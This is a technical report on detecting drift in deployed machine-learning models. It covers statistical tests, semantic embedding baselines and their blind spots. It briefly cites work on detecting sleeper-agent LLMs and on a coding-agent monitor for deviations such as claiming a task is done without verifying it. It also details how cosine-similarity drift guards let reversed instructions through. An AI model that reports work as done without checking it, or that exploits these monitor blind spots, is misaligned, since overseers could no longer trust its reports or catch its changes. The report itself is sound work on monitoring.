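# Detecting drift in deployed machine-learning models, and the limits of comparison with a semantic baseline

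## What a drift monitor compares and how it decides to raise an alarm

Drift detection means checking whether a deployed machine-learning model's inputs or outputs still resemble those from a period when the model worked acceptably. Engineers train and test a model on past data, so it can begin to make more mistakes when customers change their habits, sensors wear out, or a supplier replaces a piece of software, even if nobody has changed the model. A drift monitor is a program that compares recent data with a stored sample, called the reference or baseline, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount.

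Banks routinely run such checks on the scorecards they use to grant credit, where the data are columns of numbers and categories, such as income or age. Text and images do not come in columns, so many newer monitors use a neural network to turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar items. A reference stored in this form is a semantic baseline, and it lets the monitor compare new items by meaning rather than wording. Researchers disagree about how useful this comparison is, and in particular about whether a measured difference is evidence of harm.

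### Why monitors compare distributions at all

Counting a model's mistakes requires knowing the correct answers. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank that takes on 100 customers whose average probability of default over the next 12 months is 5%, according to its scorecard. If the scorecard is accurate, about five will default. The bank can check this only when the year is over, but in the meantime it can compare this month's applicants with those used to build the scorecard.

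Labels in production often never arrive. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, note that they "arrive late, never, or are removed by corrective action". For instance, a bank that declines a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

Comparing distributions is thus a substitute for measuring error, and a better one than comparing averages. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that one attribute can shift towards riskier customers while another shifts towards safer ones, leaving the average predicted risk unchanged. An analyst who looks only at that average would conclude that nothing has happened.

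### What can change, and how fast

Suppose that a retailer uses a model to sort customer messages into three queues: billing, delivery and technical support. Write $X$ for a message and $Y$ for the queue where it belongs. The joint distribution of the two factors as

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y\mid X)\,P(X),$$

and either factor can move.

Input drift is a change in $P(X)$, the distribution of what the model receives. For example, after the retailer opens a chat window, customers send six-word fragments instead of full paragraphs. Label shift is a change in $P(Y)$, the mix of correct answers, while the messages within each class stay similar to those before. This happens when a courier strike doubles the share of delivery complaints. Label shift normally changes $P(X)$ as well, because more delivery complaints mean more messages about parcels, so a monitor of inputs can detect it.

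Concept drift is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, the correct answer for a given input. For example, the retailer might move refunds for late parcels from billing to the delivery team. The messages and the way the model sorts them stay the same, but many of its answers are now wrong. If $P(X)$ has not changed, no statistic computed from the messages alone can detect this drift.

Behavioural drift is a change in what the model outputs for the same inputs. For example, after a vendor updates the language model behind the sorter or a colleague edits its instructions, a message that went to billing on Monday may go to technical support on Tuesday. To detect this, a monitor must send the same messages again and compare the answers. A change in the share of traffic sent to each queue, which engineers call prediction drift, is not enough to show behavioural drift, because those shares can also move when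 the customers change and the model stays the same.

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) uses "concept drift" for any change in the distribution that generates the data. It notes that some writers reserve the term for changes in $P(Y\mid X)$, also called real drift, and call changes in $P(X)$ virtual drift or data drift. This report uses "concept drift" only for changes in $P(Y\mid X)$.

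A distribution can also move when only the measurement has changed. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a scorecard treats customers with more than two credit enquiries in two months as high risk. A new lender enters the market and makes a credit enquiry on the whole population for marketing. Everyone now has one more enquiry on file and appears riskier, though nobody's risk has changed. A stability statistic measures only the size of the shift, so someone has to investigate whether the customers have really changed.

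Hinder and colleagues also distinguish four patterns of drift by how the change unfolds over time. In abrupt drift, one distribution replaces another at once, as when a product recall fills the queues overnight. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist for a time and items come from both, as when each week a few more customers use chat and a few fewer write e-mails, although the chats and e-mails themselves don't change. In incremental drift, the distribution itself changes smoothly, as when customers' vocabulary shifts over a year. In recurring drift, an old distribution returns, as when customers ask about gifts every December. A monitor whose reference data come from June will raise an alarm in December because the distributions do differ, but the alarm may not help anyone.

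### The parts of a monitor

Almost every drift monitor has the same five parts, and the retailer has to choose each one. The reference might be 5,000 messages from March, when staff checked the sorting and found it good. The current window, which is the recent data being compared, might be the last 1,000 messages. The representation puts each message into a form the monitor can compare, such as its length, the queue the model assigned, or an embedding. A distance or a statistical test then reduces the difference between the two samples to a single number. The last part is a threshold, and the monitor sends an alarm when the number exceeds it.

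Hinder and colleagues fit the existing detectors into a very similar four-stage scheme: collect the windows, build a descriptor of each, compute a dissimilarity, and normalise it. The size of a raw dissimilarity, such as 0.3, depends on the method and the data, so it can be interpreted only against a scale. The scale is usually a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed.

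A drift monitor can use a fixed reference, which stays the same until someone resets it, a sliding one, which moves forward with the stream so that each week is compared with, say, the previous week, or a growing one, which keeps its starting point and adds new data. Some detectors store no sample and instead train a model on the reference data, treating a rise in the model's error as a signal of drift. Cumulative-sum detectors add up small deviations as they arrive instead of comparing two windows.

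Each of these choices affects which changes the monitor can detect. A monitor that records only message length will not react when customers start writing about a different product in messages of the same length. A sliding reference gradually comes to include the changed data, which makes the change harder to detect.

### Four ways to measure the difference

The population stability index is the standard measure in credit scoring. The analyst divides the data into $k$ bins and writes $q_j$ for the share of the reference in bin $j$ and $P_j$ for the share of the current window. The index is

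$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (P_j - q_j)\,\ln\!\left(\frac{P_j}{q_j}\right).$$

Each bin contributes its change in share multiplied by the logarithm of its relative change. The two factors always have the same sign, so contributions never cancel. Take the retailer's three queues as the bins:

| Queue | Reference $q_j$ | Current $P_j$ | $P_j - q_j$ | $\ln(P_j/q_j)$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
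| Billing | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Delivery | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Technical | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.241 |

Whether 0.241 counts as a large change depends on which thresholds the retailer uses. By the rule of thumb that du Pisanie and colleagues attribute to Lewis, values below 0.1 indicate no substantial change, values from 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and higher values a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2. The doubling in the share of technical questions is therefore a small change by Lewis's rule but a significant one by *Metric Hub*'s.

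These cut-offs also stay the same however much data went into the calculation. When nothing has changed and the reference shares are taken as exact, the index multiplied by the window size roughly follows a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. With three bins and a window of 100 messages, chance alone pushes the index above 0.06 one time in twenty; with 10,000 messages, the corresponding value is 0.0006. With ten bins and 100 messages, about a third of stable windows would exceed 0.1. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a remedy that doesn't rely on a theoretical distribution, which is to draw many artificial windows from the reference shares, compute the index for each, and use the upper tail of the results as the threshold. Empty bins are a harder problem, because the index is infinite if a category is present in one sample and absent from the other.

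The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic does away with bins for quantities that have an order, such as message length. Let $F_R(x)$ be the share of reference values up to $x$, and $F_C(x)$ the same share in the current window. Then

$$D = \max_x \left| F_R(x) - F_C(x) \right|,$$

the widest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves. If 40% of the March messages had at most 20 words and 65% of this week's do, $D$ is at least 0.25. For continuous data and large samples, the behaviour of $D$ under no change depends only on the sample sizes, which makes the p-value easy to compute. With 1,000 messages on each side, a gap above roughly 0.06 is significant at the 5% level.

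A significance test checks for any difference at all, and with enough data it nearly always finds one. Du Pisanie and colleagues compare a development sample of 100,000 clients, half of them men, with a later sample of the same size that is 50.5% men. They obtain a p-value of 0.15% and reject stability, over a change that they expect most practitioners to ignore. Their calculation treats the 50% as exact. Allowing for sampling error in both samples raises the p-value to about 2.5%, which still leads to rejection at the usual level. The stability index for the same change is 0.0001.

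This statistic is also hard to apply to embeddings, because it handles one number at a time and an embedding may have several hundred. Hinder and colleagues describe the usual workaround, which is to test each dimension separately and divide the significance level by the number of dimensions. For 384 dimensions, a 5% level becomes 0.013% per test. These tests still miss changes that affect only the correlations between dimensions.

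Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole vectors. It starts from a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that gives a high value to similar items and a low value to dissimilar ones. With $n$ reference items $X_i$ and $m$ current items $Y_j$, *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard unbiased estimate of its square, for a test it credits to Gretton and colleagues:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq i'} k(X_i,X_{i'}) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j\neq j'} k(Y_j,Y_{j'}) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(X_i,Y_j).$$

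The estimate of squared MMD is the average similarity within the reference, plus the average similarity within the current window, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If these averages are 0.62, 0.58 and 0.55, the result is 0.10. When both samples come from the same distribution, items are on average about as similar to the other sample as to their own, so the estimate is close to zero. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy because it can also be defined as the largest difference between a function's average values under the two distributions, where the function comes from a restricted, smooth family.

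The scale of MMD depends on the kernel, so analysts usually compute a p-value with a permutation test. They pool the two samples, randomly split the pool into two groups of the original sizes, recompute MMD, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an MMD at least as large as that of the original samples.

The classifier test turns the problem over to machine learning. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) sets out the steps for samples of equal size. Label every reference item 0 and every current item 1, shuffle, and split the result into a training part and a test part. Train a classifier on the training part to tell old items from new, then measure its accuracy on the $n_{\text{te}}$ items held back:

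$$\hat t = \frac{1}{n_{\text{te}}} \sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{te}}} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\text{predicted label}_i = \text{true label}_i\right].$$

If the distributions are identical, the classifier has nothing to learn and its accuracy stays near one half. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes the chance variation in accuracy as approximately normal around 1/2, with variance $1/(4n_{\text{te}})$. To be significant at the 5% level, accuracy therefore has to exceed about 58% on 100 held-back messages, or about 53% on 1,000. The held-back messages cannot be used to train the classifier, which makes the test a poor choice for small samples. The type of classifier also limits which changes the test can detect. For example, a linear model will miss a change that only a curved boundary could separate.

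Commercial tools use this test on embeddings. Evidently AI's documentation page *Embeddings drift* lists a classifier as the default method. On data sets of more than 1,000 observations, the tool reports drift when the classifier's AUC exceeds 0.55. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is here the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen new item a higher "new" score than a randomly chosen old one, so guessing would give 0.5. For smaller data sets, the tool compares the AUC with the 95th percentile of a random classifier's AUC. This fixes a false alarm rate, whereas the rule for larger data sets fixes a minimum size of change. A minimum size avoids the problem of the 50.5% men, but the choice of 0.55 still needs a justification.

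### The semantic baseline in its simplest form

A much plainer calculation is enough to build a semantic baseline. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, write it out in three lines, for a model's responses; it works in the same way for incoming messages. Average the $N$ reference embeddings $\mathbf e_i$ into a centroid, score a new item $x$ by its distance from that centroid, and standardise the score:

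$$\mathbf c = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf e_i, \qquad d(x) = 1-\cos(\mathbf e_x,\mathbf c), \qquad z(x)=\frac{d(x)-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reference items' distances from their centroid. Suppose that for the March messages $\mu$ is 0.30 and $\sigma$ is 0.08. A new message with cosine similarity 0.46 has distance $1 - 0.46 = 0.54$, so its $z$ is $(0.54 - 0.30)/0.08 = 3.0$, and a monitor with a threshold of 2.5 flags it.

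A threshold flags a single message, but drift is a property of a whole window of messages. A monitor can count how many messages in the window exceed the threshold. It can also average the reference embeddings and the current embeddings separately and measure the distance between the two averages, a method Evidently AI describes on its blog. IBM's watsonx.governance offers a related metric for generative AI. Customers supply embeddings with their baseline data, and the software computes cosine and Euclidean distances and derives the threshold from their distribution.

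The Euclidean distance between two centroids is the special case of MMD in which the kernel is the dot product of two embeddings. This distance reflects only differences in the mean, while richer kernels also respond to differences in spread and shape. The retailer's centroid lies somewhere between billing, delivery and technical questions, possibly where no real message has fallen. A message on a new subject that falls there can score as more normal than an everyday billing question.

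### Measuring the monitor

A monitor can miss real changes and raise false alarms. For example, a monitor might check 100 days of traffic, 10 with a real change and 90 without, and raise an alarm on 8 of the 10 and 9 of the 90. Its recall, the share of real changes that it flags, is 80%. Its false alarm rate, the share of unchanged days on which it raises an alarm, is 9/90, or 10%. Its precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 8/17, or 47%. Unlike recall and the false alarm rate, precision depends on how common real changes are, so a measured false alarm rate is of little use for judging whether an alarm is right unless that frequency is also known.

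Lowering the threshold increases recall but also causes more false alarms. AUC summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen changed day receives a higher drift score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. The classifier test also uses AUC, but to measure how far apart two samples are rather than how good a monitor is.

Detection delay is the time, or the number of observations, between a change and the alarm. It trades off against the other measures. At 200 messages a day, a window of 1,000 messages takes five days to fill with new data. A smaller window reacts sooner, but the statistics computed from it fluctuate more.

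Hinder and colleagues explain why no monitor can be guaranteed to detect every change. Smaller changes take more data to separate from noise, and since changes can be arbitrarily small, no fixed sample size is enough for all of them. The researchers therefore put control of false alarms first, but also require the detector to raise an alarm more often when there is drift than when there is none, which rules out a program that never raises one. Repeated testing makes false alarms harder to control. A test at the 5% level, run daily on unchanged data, produces about 18 false alarms a year, and heavily overlapping windows make the p-values even harder to interpret.

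### What practitioners monitor

Two literature reviews led by Hira Naveed of Monash University survey current practice. Both are "multivocal", meaning they cover academic papers and grey literature such as tool documentation, blogs and preprints. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, cover 136 studies and exclude large language models. Data drift, their name for input drift, accounts for 18% of the monitored aspects in the formal literature and 26% in the grey literature. Under data drift, they list the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for 19 studies, the stability index for nine and MMD for one. They excluded papers that only propose a new detection method, so the single entry for MMD reflects its use in complete monitoring systems, not its standing in research.

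The 2026 review covers 94 sources, 50 of which deal with generative AI. The most frequently monitored properties are operational performance (latency, errors, cost), feature drift, safety and prediction drift. Concept drift appears in only two sources, whereas it was the second most common aspect of model behaviour in the 2025 review. Part of this difference is probably due to definitions, because the 2025 review classifies some methods that compare distributions without labels as concept drift methods, and these cannot isolate a change in $P(Y\mid X)$.

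Naveed and colleagues find that embedding comparison is far less common than simple thresholds, distribution distances and fixed rules. For generative systems, they find that practitioners prefer to have a second language model grade the outputs. They list drift in embeddings and in language-model outputs among the open problems. Fifteen of their sources report trouble with alert quality and with setting thresholds, including engineers who stop reacting after too many alarms.

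Of the 94 sources in the corpus, 39 are tool websites, so the counts partly reflect what vendors offer rather than what engineers use. Evidence that the tools work is also limited. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and 9 evaluate monitoring in live production.

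## The case for comparing live inputs with a semantic baseline

Labels arrive late or never, but every request to a model includes an input, which a program can compare with the reference within seconds. Suppose the retailer's customers start writing about a product that did not exist in March. The team tested the sorter on March messages, so it can't assume that the sorter handles the new ones equally well. An input monitor can flag the change on the first day, before anyone complains and without labels showing the correct queue.

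With embeddings, the same argument applies to text. A monitor that counts words treats "parcel" and "package" as unrelated, but an embedding model places them close together. A change of wording should therefore shift the embeddings much less than a change of subject. Engineers hope to detect, for instance, a new topic in customer chats or a wave of phishing e-mails unlike those in the training data.

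The strongest version of this view holds that the model is receiving inputs unlike those its developers tested it on, and that this is a good reason to read some messages and label a few. It does not claim that the model is making mistakes. Whether models usually make more errors on such inputs is a separate, empirical question.

The Microsoft paper *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. It describes a monitor for an office assistant with hundreds of millions of users. Privacy rules prevent the engineers from reading users' queries, although the software can always access them. A language model inside the protected environment therefore labels each query by intent, tone, subject and other attributes. These labels and a few measured properties, such as word count, describe each query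 along 21 dimensions, and only these descriptions leave the environment.

The team compared a week of traffic from April 2026 with the test set that staff had assembled by hand for Excel tasks. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions and 0 means no closer than a random reshuffling, the old test set scored 0.284. A synthetic set that the team generated to match the traffic scored 0.917. The assistant's average accuracy grade, on a five-point scale, was 4.29 on the old set and 3.71 on the matched set, so the old tests had apparently overstated its accuracy.

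This is good evidence that a test set can be a poor match for live use, but weaker evidence for drift monitoring. Staff had built the old set to cover the product's functions, so it may never have resembled the traffic. A language model graded the assistant's work on both sets. A language model also wrote the queries in the second set, so some of the drop in grades may come from the queries being synthetic rather than from their closer match to users.

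### From image classifiers to text embeddings

Much of the case for learned representations comes from *Failing Loudly* (2018), a study of images presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton tested which combination of representation and statistical test detects a shift from the fewest examples. They used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and altered the test images by adding noise, rotating and shifting images, removing images of one class, and combining several changes. They varied the strength of the change, applied it to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images, and gave the detectors between 10 and 10,000 images. They ran each experiment on five random splits of the data and tested at the 5% significance level.

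The representations ranged from raw pixels to the outputs of a classifier trained to recognise the objects. The classifier gives each class a probability, such as 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", and the researchers tested whether the distribution of these probabilities had changed. They also tried the classifier's final labels alone, several ways of compressing the pixels to 32 numbers, and the classifier test. The table gives the share of shifts that some of these detectors found.

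| Representation and test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, Kolmogorov–Smirnov on each | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Class probabilities, Kolmogorov–Smirnov on each | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Final labels only, chi-square | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| Network trained to tell old from new | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

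Class probabilities did best overall, and anyone who runs a classifier already has them. They beat the final labels by a wide margin, presumably because rotating a picture of a cat can make the classifier less certain long before its answer changes. Testing each dimension separately with a strict correction worked about as well as testing all dimensions together, which surprised the researchers.

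Small changes remained hard to detect. With 1,000 images, the class-probability test detected 96% of large shifts but only 40% of small ones. It detected 54% of shifts that affected just a tenth of the images. The tests could also detect differences that nobody would care about. They flagged a shift between MNIST's own training and test sets, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

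In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) later reran three of the detectors and got detection rates that differed from the published ones by 0.03 to 0.053 on average. This makes the original measurements more credible, but they did not rerun the test on class probabilities, which had performed best.

The study supports semantic baselines only indirectly. The class probabilities come from the monitored model itself, so they shift when the images change in a way that affects that model's output. A general text-embedding model, by contrast, has learned nothing about the retailer's queues. When the researchers used MMD, the best representation for most sample sizes came from an *untrained* autoencoder, which compresses the image using random weights, so its usefulness could not have come from anything it had learned about the image's content. The researchers left language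 to future work.

However, embeddings have an advantage over class probabilities. A chatbot has no fixed list of classes, and a classifier has to assign a message on a new subject to one of its existing classes, perhaps with high confidence. An embedding model can give that message its own position.

### Counting messages in clusters

The simple semantic baseline reduces the whole reference to one average. A clustering monitor keeps more of its structure by dividing the reference into groups and tracking the size of each. For the retailer it would work as follows:

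1. Embed the 5,000 reference messages from March.
2. Run a clustering algorithm such as k-means, which places $k$ centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the centres settle.
3. Store the centres and the share of reference messages in each cluster.
4. Embed each new message and assign it to the nearest stored centre. The centres stay where they are.
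5. Compare the new shares with the stored ones.

The last step turns an embedding problem back into the familiar one of comparing two histograms, and the population stability index would do if no cluster were ever empty. A safer choice is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which Levit and colleagues use for their labels. It compares each list of shares, $P$ and $Q$, with the average of the two, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

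$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2\ln 2}\left(\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{m_j}+\sum_j q_j\ln\frac{q_j}{m_j}\right)}.$$

Here $m_j$ is zero only if both shares are zero, and such a cluster contributes nothing, so the distance always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that k-means finds four clusters in the March messages and that an engineer, after reading a few messages from each, gives them names:

| Cluster | March | This week |
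|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Late parcels | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Log-in trouble | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Faulty devices | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.13. The stability index is 0.098, just under the rule-of-thumb limit of 0.1, even though the share of complaints about faulty devices has doubled. With a window of 1,000 messages and four clusters, chance alone would push the index above roughly 0.008 only one time in twenty, so the change is almost certainly real. The engineer can also see which group grew and read its messages, which is harder when the alarm is a single distance.

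The number of clusters is a compromise. With few clusters, messages can change a lot within a cluster without affecting the counts. If furious complaints about invoices replace all the polite ones, the "Invoices" share may stay at 0.40. With many clusters, the counts become noisy. For 100 clusters and 1,000 messages, the stability index averages about 0.1 when nothing has changed, so nearly half of all stable windows would exceed the rule-of-thumb limit.

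A new subject is also a problem because it has no cluster of its own. Messages about a recalled charger will probably go to "Faulty devices" and raise its count. But if messages on a new subject are spread across the existing clusters in the usual proportions, the counts will not change. The monitor can partly compensate by also recording how far messages lie from the nearest cluster centre.

Levit and colleagues avoid unnamed clusters by defining their categories in advance, which makes the results easier to read but limits the monitor to differences somebody anticipated. To make the distance $d$ easier to interpret, they shuffle one list of shares among the categories 50,000 times, compute the average distance $\bar d$, and report $\max(0,\,1-d/\bar d)$. Unlike a permutation test on individual messages, this calculation does not account for sample size, so it indicates how large a difference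 is but not whether chance could explain it.

### Scoring prompts against written examples

A team can also write its reference by hand. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a tool for coding agents, which are language models that write and run software. In long sessions, these agents forget a user's instructions or repeat mistakes the user has already pointed out. The tool stores short descriptions of good working habits, which Wang calls positive anchors, such as checking a new release by opening the live page. It also stores descriptions of bad habits, called negative anchors, such as assuming that the release worked because the server's status is active.

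For each prompt $q$, the tool computes the cosine similarity between the embedding $e(q)$ and that of every anchor. It then takes the weighted average over the three closest positive anchors, does the same for the three closest negative ones, and subtracts:

$$s^{\pm}(q)=\frac{\sum_{a\in \mathrm{top}_3(A^{\pm})} w_a\cos(e(q),e(a))}{\sum_{a\in \mathrm{top}_3(A^{\pm})} w_a},\qquad \mathrm{drift}(q)=s^{+}(q)-s^{-}(q).$$

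Despite its name, a low drift score indicates deviation. The tool classifies a prompt as aligned if its score is above 0.05 and as a deviation if its score is below −0.032. For example, if a prompt's average similarity is 0.47 to the positive anchors and 0.51 to the negative ones, its score is 0.47 − 0.51 = −0.04, so the tool raises an alert and shows the agent the anchors that matched. The tool also raises an alert if the prompt's similarity to any single negative anchor is 0.538 or more.

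Wang tested the tool on 100 invented prompts, half of them deviations. The first anchors were maxims such as "verify before claiming done", and they gave an AUC of 0.51, no better than guessing. Rewriting the maxims as first-person sentences about concrete tasks raised the AUC to 0.79. Using the top three anchors instead of the average of all anchors added less than 0.001, and switching to a multilingual embedding model raised the AUC to 0.84. Wang then added ten negative anchors modelled on the prompts the tool had got wrong, which raised the AUC to 0.92 on the same 100 prompts.

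Wang acknowledges that the last figure is not an estimate of how the tool would do on new prompts. The abstract gives an AUC of 0.83 on prompts from real sessions, but in the section on that test, Wang describes only how it was built and says the results will come later. Wang also developed the tool. A simpler baseline, which embeds a list of generic words for bad behaviour, already reaches 0.75 on the invented prompts.

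Wang also tested whether the alerts help. Six language models answered 20 deviation prompts with and without an alert, and a seventh model graded the answers from 0 to 1. The average grade rose by 0.010 with the alert, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The models improved significantly on one of four specific behaviours, becoming less willing to go along with invented past agreements, but this result would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests.

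The most useful finding here is the increase from 0.51 to 0.79 when Wang rewrote the anchors to match the grammatical form of real prompts. Wang attributes the gain to that form rather than to the content. If Wang is right, a monitor meant to compare meanings is partly comparing grammatical form, because the embeddings reflect both. The tool also doesn't directly measure how the agent behaves, because it scores the user's prompts.

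### What the embedding loses

A semantic monitor can lose information when the embedding model turns a message into a vector, and again when a statistic reduces many vectors to one number. These two losses require different fixes.

The monitor receives only $f(X)$, where $f$ is the embedding model and $X$ is the message. If $f$ gives two different messages the same vector, no later calculation can tell them apart. More generally, if the messages change but the distribution of $f(X)$ stays the same, every test on the embeddings will raise an alarm exactly as often as if the messages had not changed. Detecting such a change requires a different representation, because more data or a better test would not help.

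Rabanser and colleagues concede that, for all the compressed representations they tried, it is trivial to construct shifts that leave the compressed data unchanged. They suspect that such shifts are extremely unlikely unless an adversary creates them. In text, though, some ordinary changes leave the compressed data almost unchanged.

Embedding models can miss differences in meaning that depend on a number. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For the question of who owns over 15% of a company, one answer names an investor with a 20% stake and the other an investor with 5%. A model passes if it places the right answer closer to the question. Across 13 models and 18 ways of writing the numbers, accuracy averaged 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Models built on large language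 models averaged 56%, and older, smaller ones 51%. The best single result was 74%, on numbers such as 0.8. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which Zanbaghi and colleagues use for their baseline of safe responses, scored 50.6% on whole numbers up to 999.

The experiment suggests that the embedding loses information, but doesn't quite establish it. Deng and colleagues compare vectors by cosine similarity, which combines all the dimensions into one score. The number might still change a few dimensions without much effect on the cosine, in which case a classifier trained on the vectors could recover it. Showing that the information is gone would require showing that such a classifier fails too.

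Negation raises the same difficulty. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" produces a sentence with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating the original produces one with a similarity of 0.98, so by this measure the opposite statement is closer to the original than the reworded one is.

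Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, comes closer to separating the two losses. He audited a drift guard in a working system of AI agents. The guard compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. He gave it 56 rewrites that break the meaning, and it caught none of them. In one, "withhold the study drug" became "administer the study drug", and the similarity was 0.96. The lowest similarity among the 56 was 0.83, well above the threshold. The guard also let through all 15 rewrites that kept the meaning.

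Frias traces this to the way people write. Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully can replace nearly every word, so a measure that follows wording will rank the reversal as closer to the original. To remove this effect, he built 80 pairs covering same and opposite meanings, each with both similar and different wording, and tested nine embedding-model set-ups on them. The set-up from the working system stayed near chance. But the two strongest set-ups reached AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90 when he compared reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original.

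Those two models therefore keep much of the difference between an instruction and its reversal, and for them the loss occurs later. The best cosine threshold for closely worded pairs was far from the best one for differently worded pairs, so a guard with one fixed threshold cannot suit both. A guard using one of the stronger models performed no better than chance on texts from a separate writing session. The samples are small, with ten pairs for each combination of task, meaning and wording, and a single annotator. They show that the guard fails on these texts, but not how often such guards fail elsewhere.

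A drift monitor has one advantage over a guard of this kind: it uses a whole window of messages rather than a single pair of texts. Suppose many of the retailer's customers stop writing "my parcel has arrived" and start writing "my parcel has not arrived". Each vector moves only slightly, but they may all move in roughly the same direction, and with enough messages a classifier test could detect that shift. This works only if the embedding preserves the difference and the test statistic is sensitive to it.

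### What the statistic loses

Drift is easiest to miss when a monitor compares only centroids. Suppose that embeddings have two dimensions, with half of the reference messages at $(3,1)$ and half at $(3,-1)$. Their centroid is $(3,0)$. Later, half the messages lie at $(3,2)$ and half at $(3,-2)$. The embeddings in both groups have changed, but the changes cancel out in the average, so the centroid is still $(3,0)$ and the monitor reports a distance of zero.

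Other statistics on the same points do detect the change. The cosine distance of each message from the centroid has risen from 0.05 to 0.17, so a monitor that scores messages one by one could raise an alarm. MMD also detects the change. With the kernel $k(x,y)=\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/4)$ and many messages at each point, the average similarity is 0.68 within the reference, 0.51 within the new window and 0.44 between them. The squared MMD is $0.68 + 0.51 - 2\times 0.44 = 0.31$, well above the zero expected for identical distributions.

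With a third dimension, the one-by-one scores can miss a change too. If the reference messages lie at $(3,1,0)$ and $(3,-1,0)$ and the new ones at $(3,0,1)$ and $(3,0,-1)$, the centroid stays the same and the new messages are exactly as far from it as the reference messages, although customers may now be writing about two entirely different subjects. MMD still detects the change, with a squared value of about 0.15.

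The centroid remains attractive because it takes little compute. *Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning* (Bruin, 2025) reports that, in experiments with synthetic drift, vector-based measures respond quickly to small shifts but saturate early. Such a measure can give an early warning but then be of little use for judging how much worse the drift has become.

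*Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams* (Yang, ICML 2026) also addresses drift that leaves the centroid unchanged. Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud of points. In its simplest form, called $H_0$, one draws a ball around every point and grows all the balls at the same rate. When two balls touch, their groups merge, and the method records the distance at which this happens. Yang compares the list of merging distances for the reference with the list for the new window, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the entries of one list must move to match the other. In the two-dimensional example above, the two groups merge at a distance of 2 before the change and 4 after it, so the method would detect the change.

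Yang created three kinds of drift and compared eight features of this topological type with six older methods, using two data sets and two embedding models. When the points were rearranged without moving the centroid, the $H_0$ comparison reached an AUC of 0.858, against 0.782 for MMD, the best of the older methods. The older methods did better when the mix of subtopics changed. When only the style of the texts changed, every method had moderate success at best.

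The new method therefore complements the old ones rather than replacing them, as Yang also concludes. MMD still detected drift fairly well in the scenario designed to be hard for it. The topological method misses some changes too. In the three-dimensional example, the two groups merge at a distance of 2 both before and after the change, so the two lists are identical. Merging distances describe the shape of the cloud but not its position or direction. They also depend little on how many messages each group contains, which may be why the method did worse when only the subtopics' shares changed.

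### Changes that feature-by-feature tests miss

Testing each feature separately can also lose information about how the features combine. Suppose that half of the retailer's messages are about billing and half about delivery, and that half arrive by e-mail and half by chat. In March, all the billing questions come by e-mail and all the delivery questions by chat. By June, this has reversed. Each topic and each channel still accounts for 50% of the messages, so separate tests of topic and channel detect no change. Only a joint test, which tests the two features together, can detect it. The dimensions of an embedding can change in the same way.

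Pullu and colleagues compared feature-by-feature tests with joint tests, including MMD. They first used 20 artificial data streams from five families, in which the distribution of the inputs stays the same but the rule connecting them to the correct label changes. The feature-by-feature tests detected drift in only one family, and only because of a flaw in the program that generates the data. The joint tests detected drift in all five.

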